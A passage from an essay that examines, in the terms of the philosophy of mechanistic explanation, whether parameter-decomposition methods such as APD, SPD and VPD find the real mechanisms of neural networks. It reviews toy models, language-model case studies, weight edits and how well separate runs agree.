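Suppose the two inputs belong to unrelated circuits and are never nonzero at the same time. The two pieces on the right would then be the natural components. But because they write to the same direction, their sum also has rank one. Each input needs exactly one component whether or not the matrix is split, so both choices are equally minimal. The merging rule no longer helps, since it relies on the ranks of merged pieces adding up. Here the merged piece has no higher rank than either of its parts, and merging shortens the list of components.

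A theoretical construction called ping-pong superposition has this problem on a larger scale. It fits 64 rank-one circuits into layers 21 neurons wide, with only one circuit active at a time. Groups of eight circuits share the same source neurons or the same target neurons, so the sum of the eight matrices in a group has rank one. Eight subcomponents can therefore replace all 64 circuits with the same average penalty per input, but each would respond to eight unrelated things.

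Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some real decompositions. Some subcomponents seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when the activations pointed strongly along the direction the subcomponent reads and the other when they pointed strongly against it. For example, a subcomponent that reads $(1,-1)$ gets $+3$ from the input $(3,0)$ and $-3$ from $(0,3)$, and later parts of the network can treat positive and negative values as different signals.

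To break up such pieces, VPD adds a penalty on how often a subcomponent is needed. If a subcomponent has causal importance 1 at $n$ of the $N$ positions in a batch of text, and 0 elsewhere, the penalty is

$$\frac{n}{N}\log_2(1+n).$$

The penalty grows slightly faster than $n$. Suppose a batch has 2,000 positions. A subcomponent needed at 1,000 of them has a penalty of about 4.98. If it combines two circuits that each matter at 500 of those positions, splitting it reduces the total penalty to about 4.48, or 2.24 for each circuit. Splitting a genuine unit would raise the total to about 9.97, because the network would need both halves at all 1,000 positions.

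The logarithm also has a theoretical argument behind it. A small error in a subcomponent's weights does harm each time the network uses the subcomponent. To keep the total harm over a dataset below some limit, the weights of a frequently used subcomponent must be stored more precisely, and the number of extra bits grows with the logarithm of $n$. But Bushnaq and colleagues say they settled on this form largely by trial and error and are not confident it is the best. The penalty also adds a setting that researchers must choose. Bushnaq and colleagues recommend giving it about half the weight of the ordinary importance penalty, and report that too low a weight tends to produce fewer subcomponents, each with several unrelated roles.

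The frequency penalty makes simplicity depend on the texts as well as the matrix. One can compute a matrix's rank without running the network, but under the penalty the same rank-one matrix counts as simpler in a batch where the network seldom needs it. VPD thus measures a component's simplicity partly by how specialised its use is, which makes simplicity harder to separate from minimality.

### Is the mechanism short, or the account of it?

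None of the new mechanists' definitions requires the parts of a mechanism to be simple. A heart valve contains many cells, and a clock with twice as many gears as it needs still has a mechanism. The criterion is consistent with this, because components have to add up to the network's weights, so a wasteful network will have a long decomposition. The simplicity requirement determines where one component ends and the next begins.

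But Braun and colleagues' definition of a mechanism depends on the length of a description, so the resulting boundaries between mechanisms look like features of the description. If someone raises $\alpha$ from 5 to 50, two pieces that act together 80 per cent of the time change from one mechanism into two, although the network has not changed.

Philosophers of science have long disagreed about whether explanations are in the world or in our accounts of it. Carl Craver defends an ontic view, on which the mechanism itself explains the phenomenon, and a diagram or textbook chapter represents that explanation. William Bechtel defends an epistemic view, on which scientists explain by constructing and reasoning with such representations. Both borrowed the terms from Wesley Salmon. Brevity matters on Bechtel's view because nobody can reason with 67 million separate weights. But Bechtel also thinks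 that the heart's mechanism is in the chest, and a shorter diagram doesn't make that mechanism simpler. So neither view supports making brevity part of what a mechanism is.

Phyllis Illari argues that a good mechanistic explanation must both fit the causal structure of the world and be something people can understand and use. The requirements on parameter components divide fairly naturally along this line. The requirements that components add up to the original weights and that the network's behavior survive removals concern the network. The penalty on rank mostly concerns the reader. Minimality serves both, since it depends on which weights the network can do without. The criterion therefore has respectable precedent as a standard for good explanations, but it is more contentious as a definition of the thing explained.

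The criterion's developers have moved towards the view that simplicity depends on the reader. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) justify the grouping formula by imagining two kinds of recipient. One receives a dictionary of components along with explanations for a whole dataset, so each explanation only has to name the components it uses. The other receives the explanation of a single input and must also be sent the weights of the components involved. The size of $\alpha$ reflects how much the second recipient's burden matters, and they say it matters because longer causal graphs tend to be harder for people to understand. On this account, two researchers with different reading habits should divide the same network into different components. When Filan asked whether the method relies on a true decomposition or just finds the nicest one, Sharkey said he had not made up his mind. Even for a toy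 model he had designed himself, he could imagine that his own account was only the best of several equivalent ones.

Mechanists have also had to say how much detail a good explanation needs. Craver denies the critics' charge that mechanists think more detail is always better and any abstraction makes an explanation worse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, he holds that an ideally complete explanation will often be very unwieldy and that scientists leave out details for legitimate practical reasons. He and David Kaplan argue that completeness concerns relevant details, so adding irrelevant ones doesn't improve a model.

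Their position supports minimality, because a component that makes no difference to an output is irrelevant to explaining it, but it doesn't support any particular value of $\alpha$. On the input $(3,0)$, an account in terms of $S_1$ contains everything relevant, whereas an account in terms of the merged component also includes $S_2$, which does nothing on that input. To explain single outputs using only what is relevant, one should never merge pieces that sometimes act separately, however many names merging would save. If the phenomenon is the layer's general ability to copy pairs of numbers, both pieces are relevant and merging them adds nothing irrelevant. On their position, then, how finely to divide the components depends on the phenomenon being explained, which the description-length formula doesn't include.

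### Compression as evidence of structure

The best reply in defense of the criterion is that not everything has a short description. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, defended the reality of beliefs on these grounds. He proposed that a pattern in some data is real if the data can be described more efficiently than by the bit map, which lists every element. Whether such a description exists is a mathematical fact about the data, and doesn't depend on whether anybody has found it or could find it.

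Geometry Matters reproduces Tyler Millhouse's illustration of six checkerboard images with increasing noise. Uncompressed, each takes up 65 kilobytes. After compression, the clean image takes 1 kilobyte, the next four take 19, 30, 46 and 58, and the last still takes 65. The first image has a pattern, which lets its file shrink regardless of anyone's interests. The last has no pattern that the compression program can use, and the ones in between have a pattern to some degree.

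The same calculation works for the language model that VPD decomposed. Naming the 205 subcomponents that an average position uses takes about $205\times13.3\approx2{,}700$ bits, while a yes or no for every subcomponent would take 9,972. The first description is shorter only because most subcomponents are idle most of the time, which depends on the network and the texts rather than on the reader. It isn't exact, since keeping only these subcomponents makes the model's predictions worse, but a pattern can be real even if it is approximate. So the brevity of a description can be evidence about a mechanism without being a property of it, much as a physicist may take the simplicity of an equation as a reason to believe it.

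This reply is too weak to support the criterion. If a network has a short description, it has structure, but it may have several short descriptions that divide it differently. James McAllister raised a similar objection to James Bogen and James Woodward, who held that scientists infer a relatively small number of phenomena from their data. Data exhibit many patterns, and McAllister argued that Bogen and Woodward could not coherently explain how to tell which ones are evidence of a phenomenon. Dennett accepted that two observers could find different real patterns in the same data, one preferring a brief description with many errors and the other a longer one with few. Someone who applies Dennett's view to networks can say that components are real, but not that a network has only one correct set of them.

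A more exact measure of complexity would not remove the choice of $\alpha$. Suñé and Martínez derive a criterion for real patterns from conditional Kolmogorov complexity, roughly the length of the shortest program that produces some data given other data. These lengths depend on the programming language, but switching between two general-purpose languages changes them by at most a fixed number of bits, which matters less as the data grow. The choice of $\alpha$, however, has an effect on every input, so its influence does not shrink as more texts are added.

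The choice of $\alpha$ matters more for some pairs of subcomponents than for others. With 1,024 components, two subcomponents that are needed together 99 per cent of the time merge for any $\alpha$ below 495, and two that are needed together 1 per cent of the time stay separate for any $\alpha$ above about 0.05. Any $\alpha$ between those values, which differ by a factor of nearly ten thousand, gives the same result for both pairs. Within that range, the choice affects only pairs that are needed together at intermediate rates. If most pairs in trained networks were near the extremes, $\alpha$ would be a harmless convention with little effect on the boundaries between components, but if many were in between, the components would partly reflect the researcher's choice.

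## What have decompositions found, and do they find the same components twice?

How much the researcher's settings matter depends on what trained networks are like, and researchers have decomposed enough of them to give a partial answer. The examples range from a toy network with a single 2×5 matrix to individual matrices from a model with eight billion weights.

### Five features in a plane

The simplest test network is the one with five overlapping features, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues designed in 2022 to study superposition. A matrix $W$ squeezes five numbers, most of them zero, into a plane, and its transpose expands them again:

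$$\hat x=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x+b).$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction that stores one feature. Suppose the columns have length one and lie 72 degrees apart, and only the first feature is active, with value 1. Before the ReLU, the first output is $1+b$, its two neighbours are $0.31+b$, and the other two are $-0.81+b$. With $b=-0.31$, the ReLU sets every output to zero except the first, which is 0.69.

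Braun and colleagues take this network's mechanisms to be five matrices, each with one column of $W$ and zeros elsewhere. In the example, keeping only the first of these leaves the output unchanged. APD found components that point almost exactly along the columns, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. In a larger version, with 40 features in ten dimensions, the average was 0.996. But the components were too short, at 89 per cent of the columns' length in the small version and 94 per cent in the larger one. Braun and colleagues suspect that each component contained a little of the others to reproduce the interference between features. The small version was also so hard to train that they had to compute attributions from the decomposed network instead of the target.

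SPD largely fixed both problems. Bushnaq and colleagues report a similarity of 1.000 for both versions and lengths within about 1 per cent of the correct values. They got these results with less tuning and from several random starting points. They gave SPD 20 subcomponents for the five features, and it left 15 of the subcomponents close to zero.

Both papers describe this as recovering "ground truth" mechanisms. Researchers who choose a network's task know what it has to compute, but training determines the weights, and someone still has to decide which weights form one part. Braun and colleagues chose the five matrices because they add up to $W$, an input with one active feature needs only one of them, and each has rank one. APD optimises these same three requirements. The experiment therefore shows that the optimiser can find a decomposition that meets them, but it can't show that such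 a decomposition consists of mechanisms, since the requirements were also used to choose the right answer.

A test of the optimiser is still useful, because the training losses only approximate the requirements, and APD's difficulties show that training can go wrong. The chosen answer also has a basis in earlier work. Years before anyone proposed the three requirements, the model's designers thought of each column as the place where the network stores a feature. But they were asking how a network represents things, and a good way to divide up its representations may not be a good way to divide up its computation.

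### A hundred functions on fifty neurons

Another toy network with only 50 neurons receives 100 numbers $x_i$, nearly all zero, and has to return $x_i+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each. If each neuron computed one function, half the functions would have no neuron. The trained network makes smaller errors than that arrangement would. Braun and colleagues inferred that the network computes all 100 functions by sharing neurons among them, so they expected 100 mechanisms.

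Braun and colleagues started APD with 130 components, because some always become useless during training, and it found one for each function. Each component used largely the same neurons as the target network used for that function. When they removed random halves of the components, the error rose sharply only if they also removed those for the active inputs. Some components also partly computed a second function. This was more common in a two-layer version with 25 neurons per layer, though its components correctly spanned both layers. SPD gave cleaner results on both networks and decomposed a three-layer version with 51 neurons and 102 functions, whereas APD had struggled with more than two layers.

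However, the two methods disagreed about the matrix leading out of the neurons. APD split it into about 100 components, while SPD treated it as a single component. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues say they had originally been unsure which answer was right, and that SPD's result settled the question. The 100 components, which had counted as ground truth in January 2025, were considered a mistake in June. SPD's answer may well be better, but researchers can't check a method by its result if they use the method to decide what the result should have been.

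There is also doubt about what this network computes. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2025), a forum post from a team supervised by Stefan Heimersheim, argues that the network benefits from an accident in its design. A fixed random matrix $E$ places the 100 inputs in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and its transpose reads them out again. Without any neurons, the network would therefore return $E^\top E\,x$. This isn't quite $x$, because random directions in 1,000 dimensions are only nearly perpendicular and typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{1000}\approx0.03$. The neurons have to supply the difference between this and the correct answer:

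$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+Mx,\qquad M=I-E^\top E.$$

The second term is an unintended part of the task that mixes the inputs. According to *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, the network's advantage over the one-neuron-per-function arrangement grows with the size of $M$ and disappears when $M$ is removed. The network's good score therefore seems to come from cancelling noise, so it is not evidence that the network fits 100 ReLU functions into 50 neurons.

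If so, the inputs can still explain why both methods found 100 neat pieces in the matrix leading into the neurons. When only feature 42 is active, the network needs only the piece that reads feature 42, whatever the neurons do with the result. This would be true even if the matrix contained random numbers. The number of pieces therefore reflects how the researchers generated the data, and is only weak evidence about whether the network has 100 mechanisms.

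### Networks with parts known in advance

A fairer test needs a network whose parts are known without using the three requirements, such as the hand-built network with four wavy functions. Each function has its own neurons and an on-off input that determines whether the network adds that function to the output, so Braun and colleagues knew which function every weight served before they ran APD.

In the run they chose to show, most of the weights in each component belong to one function. Besides the misplaced outgoing weights mentioned earlier, the components contain some weights that are zero in the target network. The decomposed network's output matched the target's almost perfectly despite these errors, so matching outputs are weak evidence that the components are correct. Small changes in the settings also gave very different results.

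*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* trains a small transformer, with two attention layers of one head each, on strings of random symbols in which a special marker appears twice, the second time at the end. The network has to output the symbol that followed the first marker. With this architecture, it must do so in two steps. At the position just after the first marker, it records that a marker came before. At the final marker, it then finds that record and copies the symbol from that position.

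*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* reports that SPD recovered both steps. It used one subcomponent in each of five matrices and 11 in the sixth, which has to carry the identity of any of 128 symbols. In the first step, the network seems to find the marker by position. Removing the information about the searching symbol's position reduced that symbol's attention to the marker from 1.0 to 0.09.

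This test isn't circular, because the expected answer comes from the task and the architecture. But it is coarse, since the task requires two steps without determining how the weights should divide within each one. The decomposed network's attention pattern was also very close to the original's in the second layer (a divergence of 0.002) but less close in the first (0.385).

### A whole language model

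VPD could use up to 38,912 subcomponents in the four-layer language model. It used 9,972, including 3,709 in the first layer and 848 in the second, and the model needs an average of 205 at each position in a text. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) measured how well the model predicts text when they keep different parts of the decomposition. The last column gives the share of training compute the original model had used when it first predicted equally well.

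| What the model keeps | Prediction error | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| All subcomponents, with unneeded ones weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Subcomponents with causal importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Subcomponents with causal importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11% |
| Each subcomponent scaled to its causal importance | 2.99 | 9% |
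| Subcomponents with causal importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

With an error of 2.94 instead of 2.71, the model typically assigns about a fifth less probability to the correct next word. The drop is modest given that 98 per cent of the subcomponents are left out, but it cancels most of what the model learned in the later part of its training. When other researchers put a sparse autoencoder with 16 million units into one layer of GPT-4, the error rose to that of a model trained with 10 per cent of the compute. VPD replaced matrices in every layer, but in a far smaller model.

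A comparison with transcoders gives better evidence that the subcomponents describe the original computation. Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders to preserve the model's final output, as VPD does. Some were trained with each layer receiving the original model's activations, and with those inputs the best of them raised the prediction error by only 0.18, against 0.32 to 0.42 for VPD. But when each layer instead received the slightly wrong activations that earlier transcoders produced, their error rose by about 3, while VPD's stayed in the same range. A good copy of a layer should work on both kinds of input. The transcoders seem to have learned to perform well under their training conditions, partly by compensating for one another's errors.

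The subcomponents also reveal structure that a head-by-head analysis would miss. Many language models have an attention head that attends mostly to the previous word. In this model's second layer, one subcomponent of the query matrix and one of the key matrix together produce this behaviour, and their weights span several heads. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduces attention to recent words, while removing most of the others has little effect.

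In another case, the model assigns a probability of 0.547 to the closing ">" after "< u , v". Removing two subcomponents lowers this to 0.046, and the model then assigns more probability to other closing symbols, such as a round bracket. It evidently still has the information that something needs closing, but not which bracket was opened.

Some subcomponents also recur in similar sentences. Of the 150 that Bushnaq and colleagues found for "The princess lost her crown", 95 appear at the same positions in the set for "The prince lost his crown". The missing ones include those that indicate that the princess is female. When the researchers ran the princess sentence with only six subcomponents from the prince sentence, the model predicted "his". They take this as a sign that the model defaults to the male pronoun unless something in the sentence counts against it.

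### Changing the weights by hand

If subcomponents are working parts, someone who knows what they do should be able to change the network's behaviour by altering them. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on a subcomponent in the model's third layer that is active at the start of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", but mostly inactive on the same characters elsewhere. They kept its read direction and replaced its write direction with one that raises the probability of the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

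Bushnaq and colleagues compared the edit with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a standard fine-tuning method that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. LoRA trained on ten examples had fewer side effects than the edit on words near the emoticon, but more on text in general. With 947 examples, it had fewer on both. They chose the task because the model had a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons, and they say the example is cherry-picked. But LoRA also benefited from the decomposition, because its training examples were places where the subcomponent mattered.

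The emoticon edit shows that the subcomponent's read direction picks out emoticons. It doesn't test whether the original write direction was correct, because the investigators replaced that direction with one they chose.

Vigouroux and Sharkey tested both directions in a 12-block language model with 85 million weights, not counting those that convert words to and from activations. They decomposed it on two lines of Python code, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model completes with the libraries' usual abbreviations, "np" and "pd". Their targeted method, tPD, found 248 subcomponents for the two lines, some of which matter for only one line. Removing the subcomponents destroyed the model's ability to complete the lines and left its behaviour on other text almost unchanged.

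That result is encouraging, but tPD trains for it by penalising subcomponents that interfere with ordinary text. Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore tried an edit that tPD doesn't train for. They took two pairs of subcomponents, each with one for numpy and one for pandas, and swapped the write directions within each pair. They rescaled these directions to allow for differences in how strongly the subcomponents respond, and left the read directions unchanged. The edited model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", including inside ordinary code. Its predictions on most other text barely changed, even where it predicted "np" or "pd" for unrelated reasons.

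This is the best evidence so far that the subcomponents are working parts. If they were only convenient pieces for reproducing the right outputs, we would have little reason to expect that swapping their write directions would swap the completions. Vigouroux and Sharkey tried the swap on only these two pairs, so they did not select a success from many failures. But they note that short memorised phrases are an easy target, and that removing knowledge about the world would probably take more work.

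A successful edit also doesn't prove that the network stores something at the edited place. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* cites earlier work showing that editing a layer of a language model can change a fact that the layer doesn't store. In the paper's own experiment, on two sentences about the sports of Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods, SPD found subcomponents in GPT-2 small's first layer that respond to parts of the names. Suppressing them made the model much less likely to name the right sport. The model still answered "Tiger Woods" when asked for the most famous athlete in golf, so the edit affected the link from athlete to sport but not the reverse.

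Vigouroux and Sharkey tried a broader target on the smaller, four-layer model. They used tPD to find the parts that process CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. tPD returned 1,638 subcomponents and used about 7 per cent as much compute as the full decomposition. A model with only these subcomponents diverged from the original by about 0.6 on CSS and by at least 2 on every other language they tried. Some subcomponents were surprisingly specific. One is active on indentation in CSS but not in Python.

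### Does a second run find the same parts?

To test whether VPD consistently finds the same components, Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) ran it twice on the same language model with different random seeds. They matched each subcomponent in one run to the most similar one in the other, then averaged the similarities. They did the same for transcoders.

| What they compared | Average best similarity | Before training |
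|---|---|---|
| VPD write directions | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| VPD read directions | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| VPD subcomponents as whole rank-one matrices | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| VPD components after grouping | 0.32 | not given |
| Transcoders trained to match each layer | 0.81 | not given |
| Transcoders trained to match the final output | 0.44 | not given |

Some similarity arises by chance, because the best match among many random directions is closer than a typical one. The similarities measured before training include this effect, and VPD's agreement is well above them. But the agreement is still low, since a similarity of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees.

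The figure for whole matrices is lower because two rank-one matrices are similar only if they both read and write in similar directions:

$$\cos(uv^\top,\,u'v'^\top)=\cos(u,u')\cos(v,v').$$

If both cosines are 0.5, the similarity of the matrices is only 0.25. Exact matches have a similarity of 1 and the other similarities are at least zero, so with an average of 0.28, at most 28 per cent of the subcomponents can have an identical counterpart in the other run.

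Two runs may disagree only because they cut the same mechanism into different pieces. A mechanism of rank two or more can be cut into rank-one pieces in many ways, just as the plane in the copying layer has many pairs of axes. If this explains the disagreement, grouping the pieces should restore agreement, but it raises the similarity only from 0.28 to 0.32. This result isn't decisive, because Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune the grouping carefully, and bad groups would hide real agreement.

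Another possibility is that there is one best decomposition and training stops short of it in different places. Better optimisation would then make the runs agree, as it did for toy models. There, SPD found the same columns from different starting points, while APD needed luck to do so. The decomposition of the language model is certainly imperfect, since an adversary can still break it. But the runs may also differ because many decompositions are equally good, which Bushnaq and colleagues think is quite possible. They point out that neural networks are easy to train partly because many different settings of the weights work well.

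Their test for feature splitting gives some support to this last explanation. They ran VPD with half, the same, twice and four times the capacity of the main run. The number of subcomponents in regular use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas for transcoders it grew almost in proportion to capacity. (This test counted subcomponents that are active at least once in a million words or word fragments, whereas the 9,972 are those whose average causal importance exceeds one in a million.) This is good evidence that VPD does not keep splitting components more finely as capacity grows. All four runs also reconstructed the model about equally well and needed about as many subcomponents per input, but their write directions had low similarity across runs. So at the quality VPD currently reaches, quite different sets of components can score about the same.

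The low similarity also weakens a second result from the same test. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the share of subcomponents in the smallest run that had more than one close match in the largest, which would suggest splitting. The share was 2.7 per cent for VPD and 57 per cent for one type of transcoder. But a subcomponent with no close match also counts as unsplit, and VPD probably has many of those.

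Targeted decompositions agree better. Vigouroux and Sharkey ran tPD twice on the four-layer model with the numpy and pandas prompts. The read directions were highly similar between runs, as were most write directions, except in the matrices that determine where attention goes. They also compared a joint decomposition of both prompts with a separate decomposition of each. Of the 77 subcomponents in the joint decomposition, 69 had a strong match in at least one of the separate ones. Of those 69, 18 matched only the numpy decomposition, 19 only the pandas one, and 32 both.

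A narrow target therefore seems to make the answer more repeatable, perhaps because the problem is much easier. But Vigouroux and Sharkey caution that the subcomponents tPD finds are not identical to those of the full decomposition, because they process only the part of the activations that the target inputs use. The agreement shows that the method gives a stable answer for a chosen set of inputs, but not that the network has the same parts for a larger set.

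Repeatability doesn't prove that a decomposition is correct, since a method's training may favour the same answer each time. Transcoders trained layer by layer are the most repeatable in the table, but they also split features as their dictionaries grow. Bushnaq and colleagues say they are unsure how much weight to give these figures, and care more about whether components can be removed without changing the output. Low agreement is more informative than high agreement, because two runs that find different components can't both have found the only correct ones.

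### A method that drops the sum

*Weights Read and Write Features* (September 2026) starts from the view that a weight matrix has many possible decompositions and that the weights alone don't determine which is right. Its method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), uses the activations to choose one. It learns a dictionary of activation features and pairs each feature with one rank-one piece of the matrix. A piece is active when its feature is, and the active pieces have to reproduce the matrix's output, whereas VPD checks the output of the whole model.

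ASPD does not require the components to add up to the original matrix, or the inactive ones to be removable in any combination. *Weights Read and Write Features* reports that adding losses for these two requirements to a related method generally made it worse. The paper compares ASPD with VPD in three models. One test gives a language model four examples on which a component is active and one intruder from another component, and asks it to find the intruder, which guessing would do 20 per cent of the time. Another test removes the components that most affect a chosen feature and measures how narrowly the damage is confined to that feature, compared with removing random components.

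| | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruders found, ASPD | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Intruders found, VPD | 37% | 20% | 22% |
| Precision of edits relative to random, ASPD | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Precision of edits relative to random, VPD | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

VPD's components in the two larger models are no more recognisable than chance, and removing them is no more precise than removing random ones. But the comparison covers only one matrix in each model, of a different type each time. The results also look more like a failure of training than a fair test of VPD's requirements. On the four-layer model, VPD's subcomponents were about as recognisable as transcoder units once Bushnaq and colleagues ignored very small importance values. The same adjustment didn't help in the larger models, and adding ASPD's local training signal raised the scores only to 25 and 24 per cent.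 VPD does not currently seem to work well on single matrices deep inside large models.

The intruder test also measures something other than whether the pieces are parts of the matrix. Recall the two experts from the earlier example,

$$E_1=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad E_2=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix},$$

which reproduce the output of the 2×2 matrix $W=A+B$ on inputs along $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ without reflecting its structure. Each is active on one kind of input and gives the correct output there. They would therefore do as well as $A$ and $B$ on the intruder test, and as well on ASPD's measure of how accurately the active pieces reproduce the matrix's output. Only the requirements that ASPD drops would count against them.

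The editing test can tell $B$ and $E_1$ apart. Subtracting $B$ from $W$ removes the output on $(1,1)$ and leaves the output on $(1,-1)$ at $(4,2)$. Subtracting $E_1$ also removes the output on $(1,1)$, but changes the output on $(1,-1)$ to $(4,4)$. ASPD's good results on this test therefore suggest that its pieces are more like $B$ than $E_1$, though its training doesn't guarantee this.

Another check compares ASPD's components with a circuit that earlier researchers found by hand, which GPT-2 small uses to work out who receives something. ASPD decomposed all 72 of the model's matrices and recovered components whose behaviour fits the known roles of several attention heads. Removing one pair of components largely suppressed the attention pattern expected from the earlier work. That work provides an independent answer only at the level of heads, so the test can't show whether ASPD divided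 each head correctly.

### If many decompositions are equally good

Braun and colleagues originally wrote that APD could recover a network's mechanisms if networks consist of a unique set of mechanisms in a meaningful sense. The low agreement between runs is a reason to doubt that networks do, although better training may reduce this doubt.

The importance of non-uniqueness would depend on how the decompositions differ. If one only divides the other's components more finely, both can be right, as with the chambers of a heart and the cells in their walls. Researchers could test for this by checking whether the components from one run are sums of components from the other. The slight improvement from grouping suggests that the differences are not mainly of this kind, but the grouping was too rough to be conclusive.

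If the decompositions instead divide the same computation differently, no one can claim to have found *the* mechanisms by running one of them, though they may still have found something true about the network. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) describe parameter components as a different set of coordinates for the weights, which suggests an analogy with maps. Two maps can use different grids and still give the same distance between two towns. Likewise, two decompositions with different components may give the same description of which information an attention layer moves, or the same prediction of what will happen after an edit.

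Claims that hold in every good decomposition would therefore be better candidates for facts about the network than the components of any one run. The comparison between VPD's runs covers only the directions of the components. Researchers could repeat a case study with each run to see whether the second also has a pair of subcomponents that spread attention to the previous word over several heads, or a set that carries the type of bracket. If different components led to the same accounts, the low similarity would matter much less. Otherwise, each account would describe only one decomposition, and it would be hard to say what we had learned about the network itself.

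## Is a parameter component a whole mechanism or one part of one?

*Paper Summary* (2026), a short account of VPD by its developer, Goodfire, compares the pieces of a network to car parts and bodily organs. Later it describes an experiment that should work if the pieces have isolated "the true mechanisms of the model". These are different claims, since a brake pad is only part of the mechanism for stopping a car. We can decide between them by comparing components with the elements shared by the new mechanists' definitions: parts, activities, organisation and a phenomenon.

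### A rule for good parts

The criterion does best on parts, since mechanists count even a vector of weights spread over several layers as a part. But Franklin-Hall argued in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* (2016) that this permissiveness is a problem. On her reconstruction, mechanists want an explanation to represent causal relations, describe the proper parts and depict the system at the right level. She argues that even their most developed accounts of these requirements fail to separate correct explanations from bad ones. For example, someone could divide a heart into arbitrary parts, such as half a valve and a strip of the neighbouring ventricle, and truthfully describe how each part pushes on the next.

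*Good Parts and the Explanatory Mosaic of Science* (2022) replies with a principle that justifies the standard parts by their robust explanatory relations, which it calls the explanatory mosaic of science. Presumably a valve qualifies because surgeons and embryologists also use it in their explanations. The principle is little help with a trained network, because the network's standard parts are neurons, attention heads and layers, which interpretability researchers find unsatisfactory, and no neighbouring science has a use for any others.

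The criterion for parameter components gives researchers a rule for comparing any two ways of dividing the same weights. They count the pieces that each input needs when the others must be removable in any combination. By this rule, the rows of $W$ are gerrymandered, while $A$ and $B$ are not. The result depends on the inputs and on some of the researcher's settings, but the rule rejects many bad parts without relying on intuition.

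Minimality, however, would oddly give no reason to separate a heart's valves from its chambers. Every beat needs both, so if one beat counts as one input, no input leaves either idle. The same problem can arise in networks. Filan asked Sharkey about small networks trained to multiply the elements of a group (a kind of abstract arithmetic), whose workings other researchers had already explained in some detail. Sharkey thought that all the mechanisms in such a network might be active on every input. APD would then return the original network undivided, an awkward result that he said he was willing to accept.

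Mechanists distinguish the parts of a heart by what each does during a beat, whereas the criterion divides a network into pieces according to when each is needed.

Suppose a network performs task 1 in three steps. A detector $D_1$ recognises the relevant input, a piece $M$ moves the result to where the network uses it, and a piece $O_1$ produces the output. Task 1 occurs on 10 per cent of inputs, but other tasks also use $M$, so the network uses $M$ on every input. The setting $\alpha$ controls how coarse the components are. With $\alpha = 5$ and 1,024 components, two pieces merge if inputs that use only one of them are less than twice as common as inputs that use both. $D_1$ and $O_1$ always act together, so they merge. $D_1$ and $M$ act together on 10 per cent of inputs and $M$ acts without $D_1$ on the other 90 per cent, so they stay separate.

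The resulting component, $D_1+O_1$, is only part of the mechanism for task 1, because it can't perform the task without $M$. It is an odd part, since it contains the beginning and end of the process but not the middle. If no other task used $M$, all three pieces would merge, and the component would be the entire mechanism. Whether a component is a whole mechanism therefore depends on how much the network shares pieces between tasks.

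### Weights do not work alone

A rank-one subcomponent reads one direction and writes another. Bechtel and Abrahamsen's word "operation" suits this simple activity, since the subcomponent operates on the activations.

But a network contains more than weights and activations. In $f(x)=W_2\,\sigma(W_1x)$, the components add up to the two matrices, and none of them includes the nonlinearity $\sigma$. Without $\sigma$, the two matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix. The criterion accounts for nonlinearities when it tests components, since a component that only feeds inactive neurons can be removed, but it doesn't divide the nonlinearities up or assign them to anything. A mechanist would count the neurons as parts, because they let some signals through and block others.

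Bushnaq and colleagues explain that the effect of one subcomponent on a later one is harder to describe for the matrices that lead out of the neurons than for those that lead into them. The matrices that lead in receive what earlier subcomponents wrote directly, apart from a step that rescales the activations, so one can describe the effect of an earlier subcomponent on a later one as a weighted sum. In the matrices that lead out, each subcomponent reads from many neurons, and each neuron may respond to every subcomponent of the matrix before it.

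They have some reasons to hope these interactions are manageable. A network that stores both the city of the Eiffel Tower and a method for adding months would make mistakes if the two circuits interfered, so training should discourage interference. They also tried a rough measurement, which multiplies how much two subcomponents write to the same neurons by how much they are important at the same places in a text. If a subcomponent shares half its neurons with another, and the other is equally active half the times the first is important, the score is $0.5\times0.5=0.25$. A subcomponent's score with itself is 1.

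In the model's first layer, most scores were far below 1. Many of the high scores occurred within a component or involved a few subcomponents that interact with nearly everything. The second layer had many more interactions, which Bushnaq and colleagues think may be another sign that the layer's decomposition is faulty. They call the measure crude, and it does not show how much any interaction affects the output.

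### Connections

None of the requirements covers how components are connected. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats organisation in space and time as a distinctive concern of mechanistic explanation, because parts together produce a system's behaviour through their organisation.

The components determine the network's organisation, but that isn't enough to explain it, since the original weights also determine it completely and nobody counts a file of weights as an explanation. Each subcomponent belongs to a particular matrix in a particular layer, which fixes its place in the order of operations, and its directions determine what it can pass on. For example, if one piece writes along $(2,1)$, a later piece that reads $(1,-2)$ receives nothing from it, while one that reads $(1,0)$ receives 2 for each unit written.

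The decomposition does make some connections easier to see, particularly in attention layers. There, a query matrix acts at the position that receives information and a key matrix acts at each position that might supply it. The closer the match between query and key, the more the receiving position takes from the supplying one. A value matrix and an output matrix determine what it takes. Leaving out an adjustment for distance, the score that one head gives to position $s$ when the model is processing position $t$ is

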